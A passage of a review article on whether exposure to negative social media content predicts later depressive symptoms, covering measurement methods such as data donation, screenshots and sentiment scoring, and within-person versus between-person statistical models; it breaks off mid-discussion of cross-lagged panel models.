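# Negative Content in Social Media Feeds and Later Depressive Symptoms: What Longitudinal Studies Show

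## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Some social media users see much gloomier posts and videos than others do. Psychologists and communication researchers have asked whether people who see more negative content have more symptoms of depression and anxiety over the following days, weeks or months. Most earlier research on social media and mental health looked at how much time people spend on the platforms, and its results conflict. Research on content is newer, and there is much less of it.

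Two people can each scroll for an hour a day, one seeing mostly jokes and the other mostly tributes to the dead and footage of floods and bombings. If the second person is more depressed a month later, a researcher who recorded only their hours cannot explain the difference. The effects of different content can also cancel out across a sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a daily hour of jokes lowers a person's symptom score by one point and a daily hour of disasters raises it by one. In a sample with equal numbers of both kinds of user, hours would have no relation to symptoms, even though the content had affected everyone.

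The second person's low mood could have other explanations. Perhaps a parent died in the spring. The loss would cause sadness by itself, and it would also fill the person's feed with condolences and other people's stories of grief. Researchers call this a time-varying confounder, meaning something that changes over time and affects both what a person sees and how the person feels. Or perhaps the low mood came first and led the person to look for posts that matched it, which is reverse causation. Any study that claims to link a feed to later symptoms has to address both possibilities.

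### Feeds, valence and arousal

A feed is the stream of posts or videos that a platform shows a user. Software called a ranking system or recommender system usually picks these from a vast stock and sets their order, typically by predicting which ones the user will watch or respond to. The feed's content therefore depends partly on the ranking system and partly on the user's own behavior, such as which accounts they follow and which videos they linger over.

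Exposure means the content that appeared on a person's screen, whether or not the person attended to it. Someone who scrolls past a photograph of a car crash while talking to a friend still counts as exposed. The definition is crude, but attention is hard to observe, and a record of the screen at least shows what a person could have seen.

Two scales describe the emotional character of content. Kelly, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms*, define valence as how positive or negative the content is and arousal as its intensity or level of activation. They score valence from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive) and arousal from 1 (calm) to 9 (intense). A photograph of an empty hospital bed, with a few lines about a father's death, is negative and calm, while a video of people running from an explosion is negative and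 intense. A sleeping cat is positive and calm, and a winning goal in the last minute is positive and intense. A researcher who measured valence alone would put the hospital bed and the explosion in the same class, though a viewer might well brood over the first and be frightened by the second.

### Mood, symptoms and diagnosis

Studies in this field measure three different outcomes, which newspapers often confuse. Momentary mood is how someone feels now or has felt in the last few hours. It can fall during a short session of scrolling and recover the same day. Depressive symptoms are measured with a questionnaire that scores low mood, loss of interest and related complaints, usually over the past week or two. Diagnosed depression is a clinician's finding that a person's symptoms meet set criteria, including how long they have lasted. A dip in mood after a session doesn't show that symptoms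 rose over weeks, and a rise of a point or two on a questionnaire doesn't by itself mean that someone has diagnosable depression.

The most important questionnaire here is the Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale (CES-D), which Radloff (1977) introduced in *The CES-D Scale* for research in the general population. Its 20 items include "I had crying spells" and "My sleep was restless". Respondents report how often each one applied during the past week. Under UC San Diego's scoring, an item gets 0 points for less than one day, 1 for one or two days, 2 for three or four days, and 3 for five to seven days. Four positively worded items, such as "I enjoyed life", are scored in reverse. The total ranges from 0 to 60, and a higher total means more symptoms.

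A US Veterans Affairs review, *Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale (CES-D)*, describes the scale as a first-stage screening device and a way to estimate how common symptoms are, and states that "it is not used to make a diagnosis". This is because a person can reach 16 points, which researchers commonly treat as the threshold for notable symptoms, without any lasting complaint. Someone who had each of the sixteen negatively worded complaints on one or two days, and was otherwise happy and hopeful all week, would score exactly 16. A scoring guide for a revised version of the scale, hosted by Brandeis University, distinguishes a high score from a "possible major depressive episode", which requires low mood or loss of pleasure nearly every day for two weeks, along with persistent symptoms from other groups in the American diagnostic manual. People who score 16 or more but do not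 meet the guide's criteria for an episode have "subthreshold" symptoms.

Kelly and colleagues measured anxiety with the trait form of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory. Like the CES-D, it has 20 items, but respondents rate each from 1 ("almost never") to 4 ("almost always"), so totals range from 20 to 80. Items such as "I feel secure" are scored in reverse. The trait form measures a person's general tendency to be anxious, which ought to change slowly, whereas the CES-D covers the past seven days. Kelly and colleagues gave the trait form every two weeks and describe it as covering the previous fortnight, but it may miss short-lived changes that the CES-D would detect.

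### Diaries, panels and experiments

In a diary study, researchers question the same people daily or several times a day, which suits measuring mood. For example, in *Inferring a Mobile User's Valence and Arousal through On-Screen Text Analysis*, Džubur and Pejović used a phone app to ask 12 people how they felt at intervals over two weeks, and collected 787 answers. In a panel study, researchers survey the same people in two or more waves, weeks to years apart, and can check whether exposure at one wave predicts symptoms at the next. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to treatments, such as a gloomier feed or a week without Facebook. Random assignment should divide the recently bereaved and the already depressed about equally between the groups, a protection that diary and panel studies lack.

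### From hours to content

Panel studies of time spent on social media have reached different conclusions. *The Longitudinal Association Between Social-Media Use and Depressive Symptoms* (Heffer, Good and colleagues, 2019) tested a popular claim about American teenagers. In 2018, Jean Twenge and colleagues had found that teenagers' social media use and depressive symptoms both rose between 2010 and 2015, and had suggested that the rise in use was causing the rise in symptoms. But their surveys questioned different teenagers each year, so they could not tell which came first for any individual. Heffer and colleagues instead followed the same people over time, surveying about 600 Ontario schoolchildren, 12 years old on average, twice, a year apart, and 1,132 undergraduates once a year for six years. Participants reported their daily hours on social media in five bands, from none to five or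 more, and filled in versions of the CES-D, a questionnaire about depressive symptoms.

Use did not predict later symptoms in either sample. The researchers report the association as a standardised coefficient (β), the number of standard deviations by which later symptoms differ when earlier use is one standard deviation higher, with earlier symptoms and other factors such as age and exercise held constant. It was −0.04 for the schoolgirls and 0.01 for undergraduates of both sexes, all indistinguishable from zero. For the schoolboys, it was 0.15 and statistically significant at first, but lost significance once the model included demographic factors and ended at 0.145 (p = .051). Because the estimate hardly changed, "no association" is too strong a reading for the boys. Girls with more symptoms in the first year used social media more in the second (β = 0.13). Puukko, Hietajärvi and colleagues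 (2020), in *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms*, also found that symptoms predicted small increases in active use among 2,891 Finnish adolescents over five waves, while use did not predict symptoms.

A much larger American study found the opposite. In *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*, Nagata, Otmar and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 11,876 children in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, a national cohort that enrolled them at age nine or ten and assessed them every year. The children reported their own hours on social media, and caregivers rated the children's depressive symptoms. The model compared each child with their own usual level, so lasting differences between children could not produce the result. The coefficients, with 95% confidence intervals, were as follows.

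| Interval | Higher use, then more symptoms (β) | More symptoms, then higher use (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline to year 1 | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.09) | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.02) |
| Year 1 to year 2 | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.12) | 0.00 (−0.007 to 0.01) |
| Year 2 to year 3 | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.14) | 0.00 (−0.003 to 0.02) |

When a child's social media use rose above its usual level, slightly more symptoms followed a year later, at least from the second interval on. Symptoms did not precede higher use, and children with high average use did not have higher average symptoms than other children (β = −0.01). Nagata and colleagues call the two significant coefficients medium-sized by the benchmarks for this kind of model, but they are small in everyday terms. The symptom score had a standard deviation of 2.52 in the last year, so a coefficient of 0.09 amounts to less than a quarter of a point. The lack of a clear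 association in the first interval is not very surprising, because the children used so little social media at that age. Their average use rose from seven minutes a day to 73 over the three years, according to UCSF's *Yes social media might be making kids depressed* (2025).

The Canadian and American results conflict less than their headlines suggest. Heffer and colleagues studied about a twentieth as many children as Nagata and colleagues, and their confidence intervals for both boys and girls were wide enough to include a coefficient of 0.07, so they could not rule out an association of the size that Nagata and colleagues later reported. Their estimates for undergraduates were far more precise and do exclude it, which would fit an association that fades with age. *Social media use tied to health and development risks in youth* (Epocrates, 2026) describes a similar pattern in a meta-analysis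 of 153 longitudinal studies, where higher use was associated with more depression, most strongly in early adolescence. But there are also null results for teenagers. *Does Time on Social Media Predict Later Mental Health?* (Pedro, 2026) describes a Swedish study in which Martina Zetterqvist and colleagues followed more than 3,000 adolescents and found that time on social media at 15 did not independently predict anxiety or depression five years later.

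One response to this muddle has been to measure compulsive use instead of hours. Jason Nagata and colleagues did so when they returned to the ABCD cohort for a study published in *Pediatrics* in late 2026. *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the study used five yearly assessments of 11,279 adolescents, who were 12 on average at the start. Those with a social media account rated six signs of addiction-like use from 1 ("never") to 6 ("very often"), including failed attempts to cut back and restlessness when they could not log on. Average scores stayed low, around 2. In the middle teens, compulsive use and depressive symptoms each tended to predict a rise in the other a year later, particularly among girls. The study found no such cycle between compulsive use and anxiety.

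Symptoms preceded later compulsive use in the same cohort where they had not preceded longer hours of use. The participants were older and the measure was different, and either could explain the change in results. One problem with the measure is that one of its six signs is using social media to lift a bad mood. Teenagers who become depressed have more bad moods, so they may score higher on that item even if their habits are otherwise unchanged. That could account for part of the path from symptoms to compulsive use, but it less easily explains the path from compulsive use to symptoms.

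People recall their hours of use inaccurately, but more accurate measurement has not revealed a strong effect either. According to The Debrief's *Sweeping U.S. Study Finds Little Evidence of Smartphones Harming Mental Health*, researchers who collected usage logs directly from the Android phones of 10,099 American adults found a much weaker link between phone use and well-being than earlier work had suggested. That study covered phone use in general, not just social media, so it does not settle whether the same is true of feeds.

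Kelly and colleagues argue that duration is too coarse a measure because it lumps together very different experiences. Heffer and colleagues had already acknowledged a similar limitation in their own data, which recorded how often people used social media but not the quality of that use. By October 2026, the psychologist Peter Etchells was describing the field as moving beyond "overly simple measures of 'screen time'" in an interview for Laws (2026), *One social media habit linked to anxiety and depression in teens*.

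The Canadian panel and the two ABCD studies measured symptoms repeatedly, but none recorded what appeared on participants' screens or which posts a ranking system put there. A 13-year-old who spent an extra hour on comedy clips and one who spent it on a dead classmate's memorial page would report the same amount of time. The weak and conflicting results for time could therefore hide larger effects of content that partly cancel out. Content could also make little difference, and researchers cannot tell which is true without measuring what people see.

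## How researchers measure the emotional content people see

To test whether content matters, researchers need a record of what appeared on each person's screen and a way to score how negative it was. Both steps lose information, and while some losses only add noise to the results, others can produce a false association with depressive symptoms.

### What a platform sends and what a person sees

Platforms send people more posts than they look at. According to *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), the "For You" feed on X loads about 35 posts per request and fetches the next batch in the background while the user scrolls. If someone opens X and scrolls through four posts, only those four count as exposure, even if the person paid real attention to just two. A log of served posts would also include an earthquake video at position 20 that never came into view,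 while a perfect record of attention would leave out two of the four.

### Recalled exposure

The cheapest way to measure what people see on social media is to survey them. *Social Media Activities With Different Content Characteristics and Adolescent Mental Health*, for example, surveyed 2,105 Americans aged 12 to 18, who picked their most used platforms from a list and their average daily use from a pull-down menu. Such answers are easy to collect from thousands of people, but they don't include the posts people saw. In *Digital Data Donation With Adolescents*, Yap, Skeggs and colleagues (2025) conclude that people cannot accurately report their online behavior beyond the last few days, and that young people find it especially hard because they use their phones so often.

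Depression can bias people's recall of emotional content, which is a worse problem than vagueness. *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health* (Kelly and Sharot, 2024) cites earlier research which found that people with poor mental health are more likely to attend to negative information. A depressed teenager may therefore remember the sad videos and forget the jokes, and report a more negative feed than a happier classmate who saw the same things. A survey of teenagers who recall their feeds this way would link negative content to depressive symptoms even if all their feeds were identical, and a larger sample wouldn't remove this bias.

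### Platform server logs

Yap and colleagues rate data from the platforms themselves as the most accurate of the sources they compare, because it can include what the ranking system delivered and every click that followed. In an early study using such data, published in 2016, Moira Burke, a researcher at Facebook, and Robert Kraut joined Facebook's server logs to a panel survey of users' well-being. They counted communication by type, separating personal comments and messages from one-click likes and from posts to a wide audience, but did not score how positive or negative it was. "So sorry for your loss" and "Congratulations!" would have counted as the same kind of comment. Although the study had logged behavior and repeated measures of well-being, it therefore could not show whether more negative content preceded worse well-being.

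Few researchers outside the companies can get such logs. Yap and colleagues describe long approval processes that depend on a company's priorities and can change at short notice. They also warn that researchers have little oversight of how the company produced the data. One exception is a pilot run by Meta and the Center for Open Science, a research non-profit, which gives academics privacy-protected access to Instagram data for studies of young people's well-being.

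### Data donation

Users can also get their own records from platforms. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to a copy of the personal data a platform holds about them, normally within a month. In data donation, participants request this copy and pass it to researchers, often after software on their own device has removed private messages and names.

In *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2025) checked how much these files contain. In late 2024, they ran automated accounts on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube for nearly thirty sessions per platform, watching 20 to 25 short videos per session, and compared their own logs with the files the platforms supplied.

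| Viewing history in the file | TikTok | Instagram | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | About six months, longer for some users | Two weeks at most | Whole life of the account |
| Link to each item | Yes | No | Yes |
| Title | No | No | Yes |
| Name of the account that posted it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time of viewing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Daily time on the platform | No | No | No |
| Share of test viewing recorded | 100% | All of the home feed, none of the Reels | 99.5% |

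TikTok's file was the most reliable of the three, but it contains little detail. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) explains that each entry holds only a link and the time viewing began. Researchers have to follow the link to learn what a video showed, and some videos will no longer be available. Platforms delete some of the most disturbing material, so the missing videos may be concentrated among those that a study of negative exposure most needs.

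Watch time is also missing, but researchers can partly reconstruct it. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) inferred it for most videos in donated TikTok histories from the interval before the next video started, then compared it with each video's length. This interval indicates attention only roughly, because a person may have put the phone down instead of watching the clip to the end. The last video before a break has no usable interval.

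Instagram's file is much less useful for this purpose. It doesn't link to the posts a participant viewed, so a researcher may know which account a post came from and when the participant saw it, but not what it showed. The file also omits viewed Reels, Instagram's short videos. The viewing history that Karnam and colleagues received for their own test account covered 6 to 13 days, so even a study that collected files every two weeks would have gaps.

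### Who donates and who declines

Yap and colleagues tested whether data donation would work with British adolescents. Researchers visited schools to present the study, and 558 students signed up. Of these, 358 aged 13 to 18 consented and completed a first questionnaire. Most then joined a two-week diary study with three short surveys a day and answered 74% of them on average. At the end, participants could donate their Instagram and TikTok files, and the researchers received 150 for Instagram and 125 for TikTok.

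The paper reports donation rates of 78.9% for Instagram and 65.8% for TikTok, which match the number of files divided by the 190 participants who completed the final questionnaire. Of the 358 who enrolled, 42% donated Instagram files and 35% donated TikTok files. Some of the 358 may not have used both platforms, so these lower rates could understate willingness to donate, but they are more useful for deciding how many teenagers to recruit. The youngest students were the hardest to reach, with only 58 participants aged 13 to 15. Students under 16 needed a parent's consent.

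Adults also drop out in large numbers. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, researchers invited 1,590 survey participants to donate TikTok data. Only 430 signed up, and 203 of those never came back, so at most one in seven of those invited donated data. Many people seem willing to donate but don't finish the process. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which about 80% said they would donate, but only a third of those succeeded. People who trusted the researchers were more willing to donate and more likely to complete the process. *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024) reports that fewer than 15% of randomly selected people approached in one district of Uttar Pradesh, India, agreed to share WhatsApp data, despite fairly large payments.

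A low donation rate does not by itself bias a study. In a second Indian sample, willingness to donate did not differ significantly by age, gender, education or income. For research on depressive symptoms, the greater worry is that people decline because of what their files contain. *Donate or Create?* (2025) hints that emotional content matters. Participants asked to donate posts they had written about particular emotions finished more often when the emotion was joy. Those who declined commonly cited privacy or said they had no suitable post. Because participants had written these posts themselves, the comparison with a history of posts they had viewed is loose.

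*Digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020) recommends combining donation with questionnaires, so that researchers can learn about people who don't donate their files and adjust for the differences. This should work if, for example, boys donate less often than girls, but not if a girl withholds her file because it is full of self-harm videos and researchers can't tell this from her questionnaire answers.

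Privacy safeguards can also remove useful content. Yap and colleagues had considered examining links to the TikTok videos that participants liked. Researchers need such links to find out how sad a video was, but the ethics board objected that a like on an obscure video might identify the person who gave it. Yap and colleagues then changed their plans to exclude anything publicly traceable.

### Research access under European law

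The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two more ways to get data from the largest platforms. They can request data that is already public, and vetted researchers can request internal data to study "systemic risks", which under the Act include serious harm to mental well-being. The detailed rules for internal data took effect in October 2025.

*The Great Data Standoff* (2025) describes the data TikTok made available to researchers shortly before the paper was published. Approved researchers could use TikTok's Research API, an interface for querying the platform, to get videos, captions, hashtags and transcripts, but not the history of what the "For You" feed had shown any particular user. Files donated by users contained only a limited version of that history. Neither source included the content characteristics that TikTok's own software detects in videos.

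Researchers could combine donated files with the API by taking video links from the files and looking up the captions and transcripts, which would let them score the words in many videos. Internal logs could in principle show a whole feed as the ranking system delivered it, but researchers would still have to match the logs to the symptom scores of consenting participants. Meanwhile, several platforms have restricted or closed the older interfaces that academics relied on.

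### Browser histories, extensions and screenshots

Some researchers record what reaches participants' own devices instead of getting data from the platforms. Kelly and Sharot asked 287 people to browse the web in Firefox for 20 minutes a day over five days, and another 447 to do so for 30 minutes on a single day. Participants then submitted their browsing histories, and the researchers visited the listed web addresses, nearly always within a day, and extracted the text. In a separate check, the valence of pages hardly changed from one day to the next (r = 0.991).

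This method leaves out pages behind a password, which include most social media feeds. The analysis also excluded images and videos, and the researchers did not know how long anyone had spent on each page. People may also browse differently when they know that someone will look at their history. Forty-six participants admitted to submitting older history instead of browsing during the session. Their pages were about as negative as everyone else's, which is mildly reassuring, though they could still have chosen what to submit.

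A browser extension can record a feed by intercepting posts as the platform sends them to the browser. It can also record which posts appeared on screen, how long the person stayed, and what they clicked. Outsiders have no better way to record a ranked feed without the platform's help. But the extensions that Piccardi and colleagues describe work on a platform's website, and many people do most of their scrolling in a phone app. An extension also cannot capture the much larger set of posts that the ranking system evaluated but did not select, and some people find installing one too invasive.

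In the study by Kelly and colleagues, software took a screenshot every five seconds while a participant's phone was in use, whatever app was open. The 145 participants produced 111,270,108 screenshots over a year, or about 2,100 per person per day, which amounts to almost three hours of daily use. This method misses sound, anything on a laptop or television, and any post that appears only between two screenshots. It also captures a lot of content from outside feeds, such as text messages, email and games. Kelly and colleagues averaged all of a day's screenshots, so their scores reflect all the captured phone content and cannot isolate the posts selected by a ranking system.

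Researchers have to use software to score Kelly and colleagues' screenshots, because one full-time coder spending five seconds on each image would need more than 75 years to get through them. Trained people can, however, classify posts very consistently. In *Directly Observing and Characterizing Adolescents' Self-Generated Social Media Posts* (Boyd, Bliss and colleagues, 2026), coders sorted posts that American teenagers had written into categories such as selfies and positive talk about mental health. Their agreement was 0.88 in the first year and 0.96 in the second, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

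### Scoring text with a word list

Kelly and Sharot scored webpages with a list of words from the National Research Council (NRC) of Canada, which gives each word a valence between 0 (most negative) and 1 (most positive) based on ratings by large groups of people. The procedure was as follows:

1. Extract the paragraphs from the page and delete punctuation, symbols, emojis and links.
2. Count the strongly negative words, those with a valence of 0.25 or less. The list has 3,081 of them, including "despise" and "danger".
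3. Count the strongly positive words, those with a valence of 0.75 or more. There are 2,668, including "delicious" and "admire".
4. Divide each count by the total number of words on the page.
5. Average the results over all the pages a person visited in a day, and then over days.

A 400-word article with 12 strongly negative words and 60 strongly positive ones would get a negative score of 3% and a positive score of 15%, close to the average in the study. Kelly and Sharot acknowledge that the method ignores context. It would count "the danger has passed" toward the negative score but probably miss "he won't be coming home."

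To find out whether this mattered, they also scored the pages of their first 100 participants with another word list, by Hu and Liu, and with DistilBERT, a small language model adapted for judging sentiment. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 when two sets of scores match perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated. For negative scores, the NRC list had an ICC of 0.948 with Hu and Liu's list and 0.869 with DistilBERT. For positive scores, the figures were 0.835 and 0.812.

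These are impressive numbers, but they show only that the methods agree with each other. Two word lists that both ignore context will make many of the same mistakes. A harder test is agreement with human readers. Kelly and Sharot asked 100 people to rate ten webpages each, drawn from a set of 48, and obtained these ICCs:

| Method | Negative valence | Positive valence |
|---|---|---|
| NRC word list | 0.707 | 0.499 |
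| Hu and Liu word list | 0.680 | 0.510 |
| DistilBERT | 0.472 | 0.384 |

All three methods did better with negative text than with positive text. The language model did worst, even though it was the only one that accounts for word order. Human readers disagree with each other, so no method could have reached 1 in this test.

Kelly and Sharot tested whether the score of a whole page reflects the part a person reads. They had 19 people browse for ten minutes while a webcam tracked their eyes, and separately scored the passages that drew the most attention. The negativity of those passages predicted the negativity of the whole page (β = 0.406, p = .007), and their positivity predicted its positivity (β = 0.304). Kelly and Sharot conclude that a page's score reliably reflects what people attended to, which seems a little strong. The relationship was clear, but the group was very small, and some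 relationship was bound to appear because the passages are part of the page. The test also used ordinary webpages, where people read paragraphs, so the result may not apply to feeds, where people flick past most of what appears.

### Scoring screenshots with an image model

Kelly and colleagues scored their screenshots with Deep Affect, a model that Parry and Vuong introduced in 2021. Three image-recognition networks pick out facial expressions, scenes and objects, and a fourth combines these features into one number for valence and one for arousal. The model was trained on standard collections of pictures that psychologists use in experiments, along with people's average ratings of them. For each day, Kelly and colleagues calculated the mean valence and arousal of all a person's screenshots and how widely the scores varied. The daily means averaged 4.77 for valence and 4.58 for arousal,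 near the middle of both nine-point scales.

On standard picture collections, the model matched human ratings with 87% accuracy for valence and 88% for arousal. But those collections consist of photographs of things like snakes, babies and car crashes, while a phone screen usually mixes text, icons and small pictures. Rocklin, Garròn Torres and colleagues (2023), in *The Affective Dynamics of Everyday Digital Life*, therefore had 832 adults rate hundreds of images, including real screenshots, and compared their ratings with the model's. For screenshots, the intraclass correlation between the human and model ratings was 0.612 for arousal (95% confidence interval 0.448 to 0.728) and only 0.402 for valence (0.159 to 0.577).

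The drop from 87% to 0.402 is smaller than it looks, because an accuracy percentage and an ICC are different statistics. Agreement on valence is still modest, though, and would be poor at the low end of the interval. This is a problem because valence is the quality most researchers in this field care about. Rocklin and colleagues conclude that the model rates images much as people do, while Kelly and colleagues more cautiously call the agreement on valence "fair".

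The model's most likely weakness is text. An image model processes "Dad died this morning" as dark marks on a pale background, much like "Dad parked the car". It cannot detect sarcasm in a caption such as "best day ever" under a photograph of a flooded kitchen, although it might rate the photograph correctly. It also cannot recognize that a smiling couple on a beach includes the viewer's former boyfriend. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the model may miss nuances in text and context-dependent content, and they suggest adding language analysis.

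Current large language models can handle the first two examples, and many can interpret a picture and its caption together. Researchers have begun to use them on live feeds. Piccardi and colleagues describe an experiment on X in which a GPT model scored political posts for hostility to democracy in the few seconds the feed took to load. Researchers still need to check the scores from these better models against human judgments of the same kind of material, as the case of Deep Affect shows. No scoring method can identify the former boyfriend without information about the viewer.

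### Random and systematic error

Random error in a measure makes a real association look weaker. If the errors are unrelated to anything else, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in the measured scores that reflects real differences. Suppose the true correlation between negative content and depressive symptoms is 0.20, and a researcher measures content with a reliability of 0.40, roughly the valence ICC for single screenshots. The square root of 0.40 is 0.63, so the researcher should expect to observe a correlation of about 0.13. A study would need just under 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the true correlation, but nearly 500 to detect the weakened one. Errors in the symptom questionnaire would weaken it further.

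This correction does not apply directly to Kelly and colleagues' results, because they used daily averages instead of single screenshots. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average. Suppose each screenshot's score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point. If the errors are independent, the average of 2,100 screenshots will typically be off by 1/√2,100, or about 0.02 points. In practice, the errors are not fully independent, because a ten-minute video fills 120 screenshots and the model may score all of them wrongly in the same way. But even if a day contained only 100 distinct scenes, its average would typically be off by 0.1 points.

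Averaging also makes human ratings more reliable. For *Mapping social relevance in affective scenes*, an average of 68 people rated the pleasantness of each of 296 standard pictures, and their combined ratings had a reliability of 0.99. The usual formula implies a reliability of around 0.6 for a single rater.

Averaging does not remove systematic errors, which push scores in the same direction every time. If the model gave every screen of text a neutral 5, a woman could spend an evening reading condolence messages that a human would score 2, and her screenshots would still average 5, no matter how many were taken. Rocklin and colleagues compared ratings image by image, which does not show how much of the model's disagreement with people is systematic.

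Some systematic errors cancel out when researchers compare each day's score with the person's own average. Suppose the model scored dark screens as gloomier than they are. If a man always kept his phone in dark mode, his scores would be too low every day, and the comparison would remove the error. But if he switched to dark mode only on nights when he couldn't sleep, the error would remain. His screen would then appear gloomiest when his symptoms were worst, even if he was reading the same kind of posts as usual.

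## Telling change within a person from differences between people

When researchers compare each day's exposure with the person's own average, they cancel out some scoring errors and also change the question. They learn whether someone has more symptoms when their feed is gloomier than usual, rather than whether people with gloomy feeds have more symptoms than other people. The two questions can have opposite answers. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, gives the example that a bout of hard exercise can trigger a heart attack in some people, although for most people regular exercise is associated with a lower risk.

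### A person's average and the deviations from it

The same reversal can happen with feeds. The figures below are invented. They give the percentage of negative posts in three people's feeds over two fortnights, and each person's CES-D score for depressive symptoms.

| Person | Negative share, fortnight 1 | Negative share, fortnight 2 | CES-D, fortnight 1 | CES-D, fortnight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
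| A | 10% | 20% | 20 | 22 |
| B | 30% | 40% | 14 | 16 |
| C | 50% | 60% | 8 | 10 |

To separate the two questions, researchers split each exposure score into two parts:

exposure of person i at time t = average exposure of person i + deviation of person i at time t

B's average is 35%, so B's deviations are −5 and +5 percentage points. Statisticians call this step person-mean centring. They then give each part its own coefficient in a multilevel model, which is a regression for data with several observations per person:

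symptomsᵢₜ = a + w × deviationᵢₜ + b × averageᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢₜ

Here w is the within-person coefficient, b is the between-person coefficient, uᵢ is the difference between a person's usual symptoms and the level their average exposure predicts, and eᵢₜ is what remains unexplained on a given occasion. For the invented data, a is 25.5, w is 0.2 and b is −0.3, and nothing is left unexplained. For example, A's score in the second fortnight is 25.5 + 0.2 × 5 − 0.3 × 15 = 22.

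Within each person, symptoms rise by 2 points when the negative share rises by 10 percentage points. Between people, symptoms are 3 points lower for every 10 percentage points of higher average exposure. Fitting one line to all six observations, without accounting for which person each came from, gives a fall of about 2.6 points per 10 percentage points.

The rise of 2 is the figure to use for predicting how B will feel in a fortnight when B's feed is gloomier than usual. The fall of 3 describes how people with gloomy feeds differ from people with less gloomy ones. It could arise if A is often depressed and has muted the news, while C is a cheerful paramedic who follows every disaster. The pooled fall of 2.6 would help someone guess a stranger's score from a single fortnight of their feed, but it doesn't describe a change in anybody, so it isn't a reason to advise A to follow more news about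 disasters.

The pooled figure is an average of the within-person and between-person figures, weighted by how much exposure varies within people and between them. About 91% of the variation in these feeds lies between people, so the pooled figure is close to the between-person one: 0.91 × (−3) + 0.09 × 2 ≈ −2.6.

Hamaker (2024), in *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation*, points out that the correlation in a one-off survey is a weighted sum of the within-person and between-person correlations, with weights that need not add up to one. Suppose that differences between people account for 90% of the variation in exposure but only 10% of the variation in symptoms, and that the correlation is 0.5 at both levels. Each weight is then √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, so the survey would find a correlation of (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.3, lower than the correlation at either level.

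### The intraclass correlation

The share of variation that lies between people is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance within people)

The ICC is the same statistic that researchers use to compare human and software ratings, but here each group of scores belongs to one person instead of one picture or webpage. An ICC near 1 means that people differ from each other but hardly change, and an ICC near 0 means that everyone has much the same average and varies around it. The negative share in the invented data has an ICC of 0.88, a little below 91% because the usual calculation subtracts the differences between averages that fluctuation alone would produce.

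In the study that collected phone screenshots for a year, Kelly and colleagues found an ICC of 0.43 for the average valence of a day's screen content and 0.41 for its average arousal. More than half of the variation in each measure therefore came from differences between days within the same person, which leaves plenty of within-person change to study. Depressive symptoms were much steadier, as the variances in their depression model imply an ICC of roughly 0.8 for the CES-D.

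Symptoms are not always so stable. Usami analyzed data on Tokyo children aged 10, 12 and 14, and estimated that stable differences accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in depressive symptoms at age 10, compared with three quarters for body mass index. The questionnaire and the model were also different, but the time span probably matters most, because a person's usual mood can change far more over four years of early adolescence than over one year of middle age.

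Person-mean centring also affects how precisely a study can answer each question. Kelly and colleagues standardized valence across participants before splitting it into each person's average and deviations from that average. When a person's screen was one standard deviation more negative than usual for them, their next CES-D score was 0.36 points higher. People whose average screen was more negative by the same amount scored 0.78 points lower, but with a standard error of 2.28. This between-person estimate is too imprecise to support Kelly and colleagues' conclusion that people who generally see more negative content are not more depressed than others. Its 95% confidence interval includes a difference of 3.7 points in the expected direction, ten times the within-person estimate. The between-person estimate rests on only 145 people, whereas the within-person estimate uses about 3,500 symptom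 reports.

### What centring removes

A person's childhood or temperament cannot explain why that person felt worse in March than in April, because neither changed. A major advantage of within-person estimates is that they remove the influence of such stable characteristics, even if researchers haven't measured them. Economists get the same result with a fixed-effects model.

Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, add that centring removes the influence of a stable characteristic only if its effects are stable too. If worriers follow the news obsessively and sleep badly only during election campaigns, for example, centring won't remove the effect of a lifelong tendency to worry. It also doesn't remove the effects of things that change over time, such as a bereavement or a spell of low mood that alters what someone looks at. Mund, Johnson and Nestler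 (2021) make the same point about the more elaborate within-person models that panel researchers use.

Rohrer and Murayama also warn against assuming that causal conclusions require within-person data. An experiment that randomly assigns half its participants to a more negative feed compares different people, but it can still estimate the average effect on an individual because random assignment makes the groups alike on average.

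Without random assignment, associations between people often differ from associations within a person. For *When Adolescents' Self-Worth Depends on Their Social Media Feedback*, Schreurs, Lee and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,032 adolescents three times. Those who based more of their self-worth on likes and comments had more depressive symptoms than their peers. But the study found no sign that adolescents had more symptoms after depending on feedback more than usual, or that they depended on it more after having more symptoms than usual. A lasting difference between the adolescents, such as low self-esteem, could explain this pattern. The study measured attitudes to feedback, not the content of feeds, so it does not show whether negative posts lead to depressive symptoms.

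### Cross-lagged panel models

Centring alone does not show which came first, the gloomy feed or the symptoms. Panel researchers have mostly tackled that with the cross-lagged panel model. It consists of two equations, one for each direction:

symptomsₜ = a + b × symptomsₜ₋₁ + c × exposureₜ₋₁ + error

exposureₜ = a′ + b′ × exposureₜ₋₁ + c′ × symptomsₜ₋₁ + error

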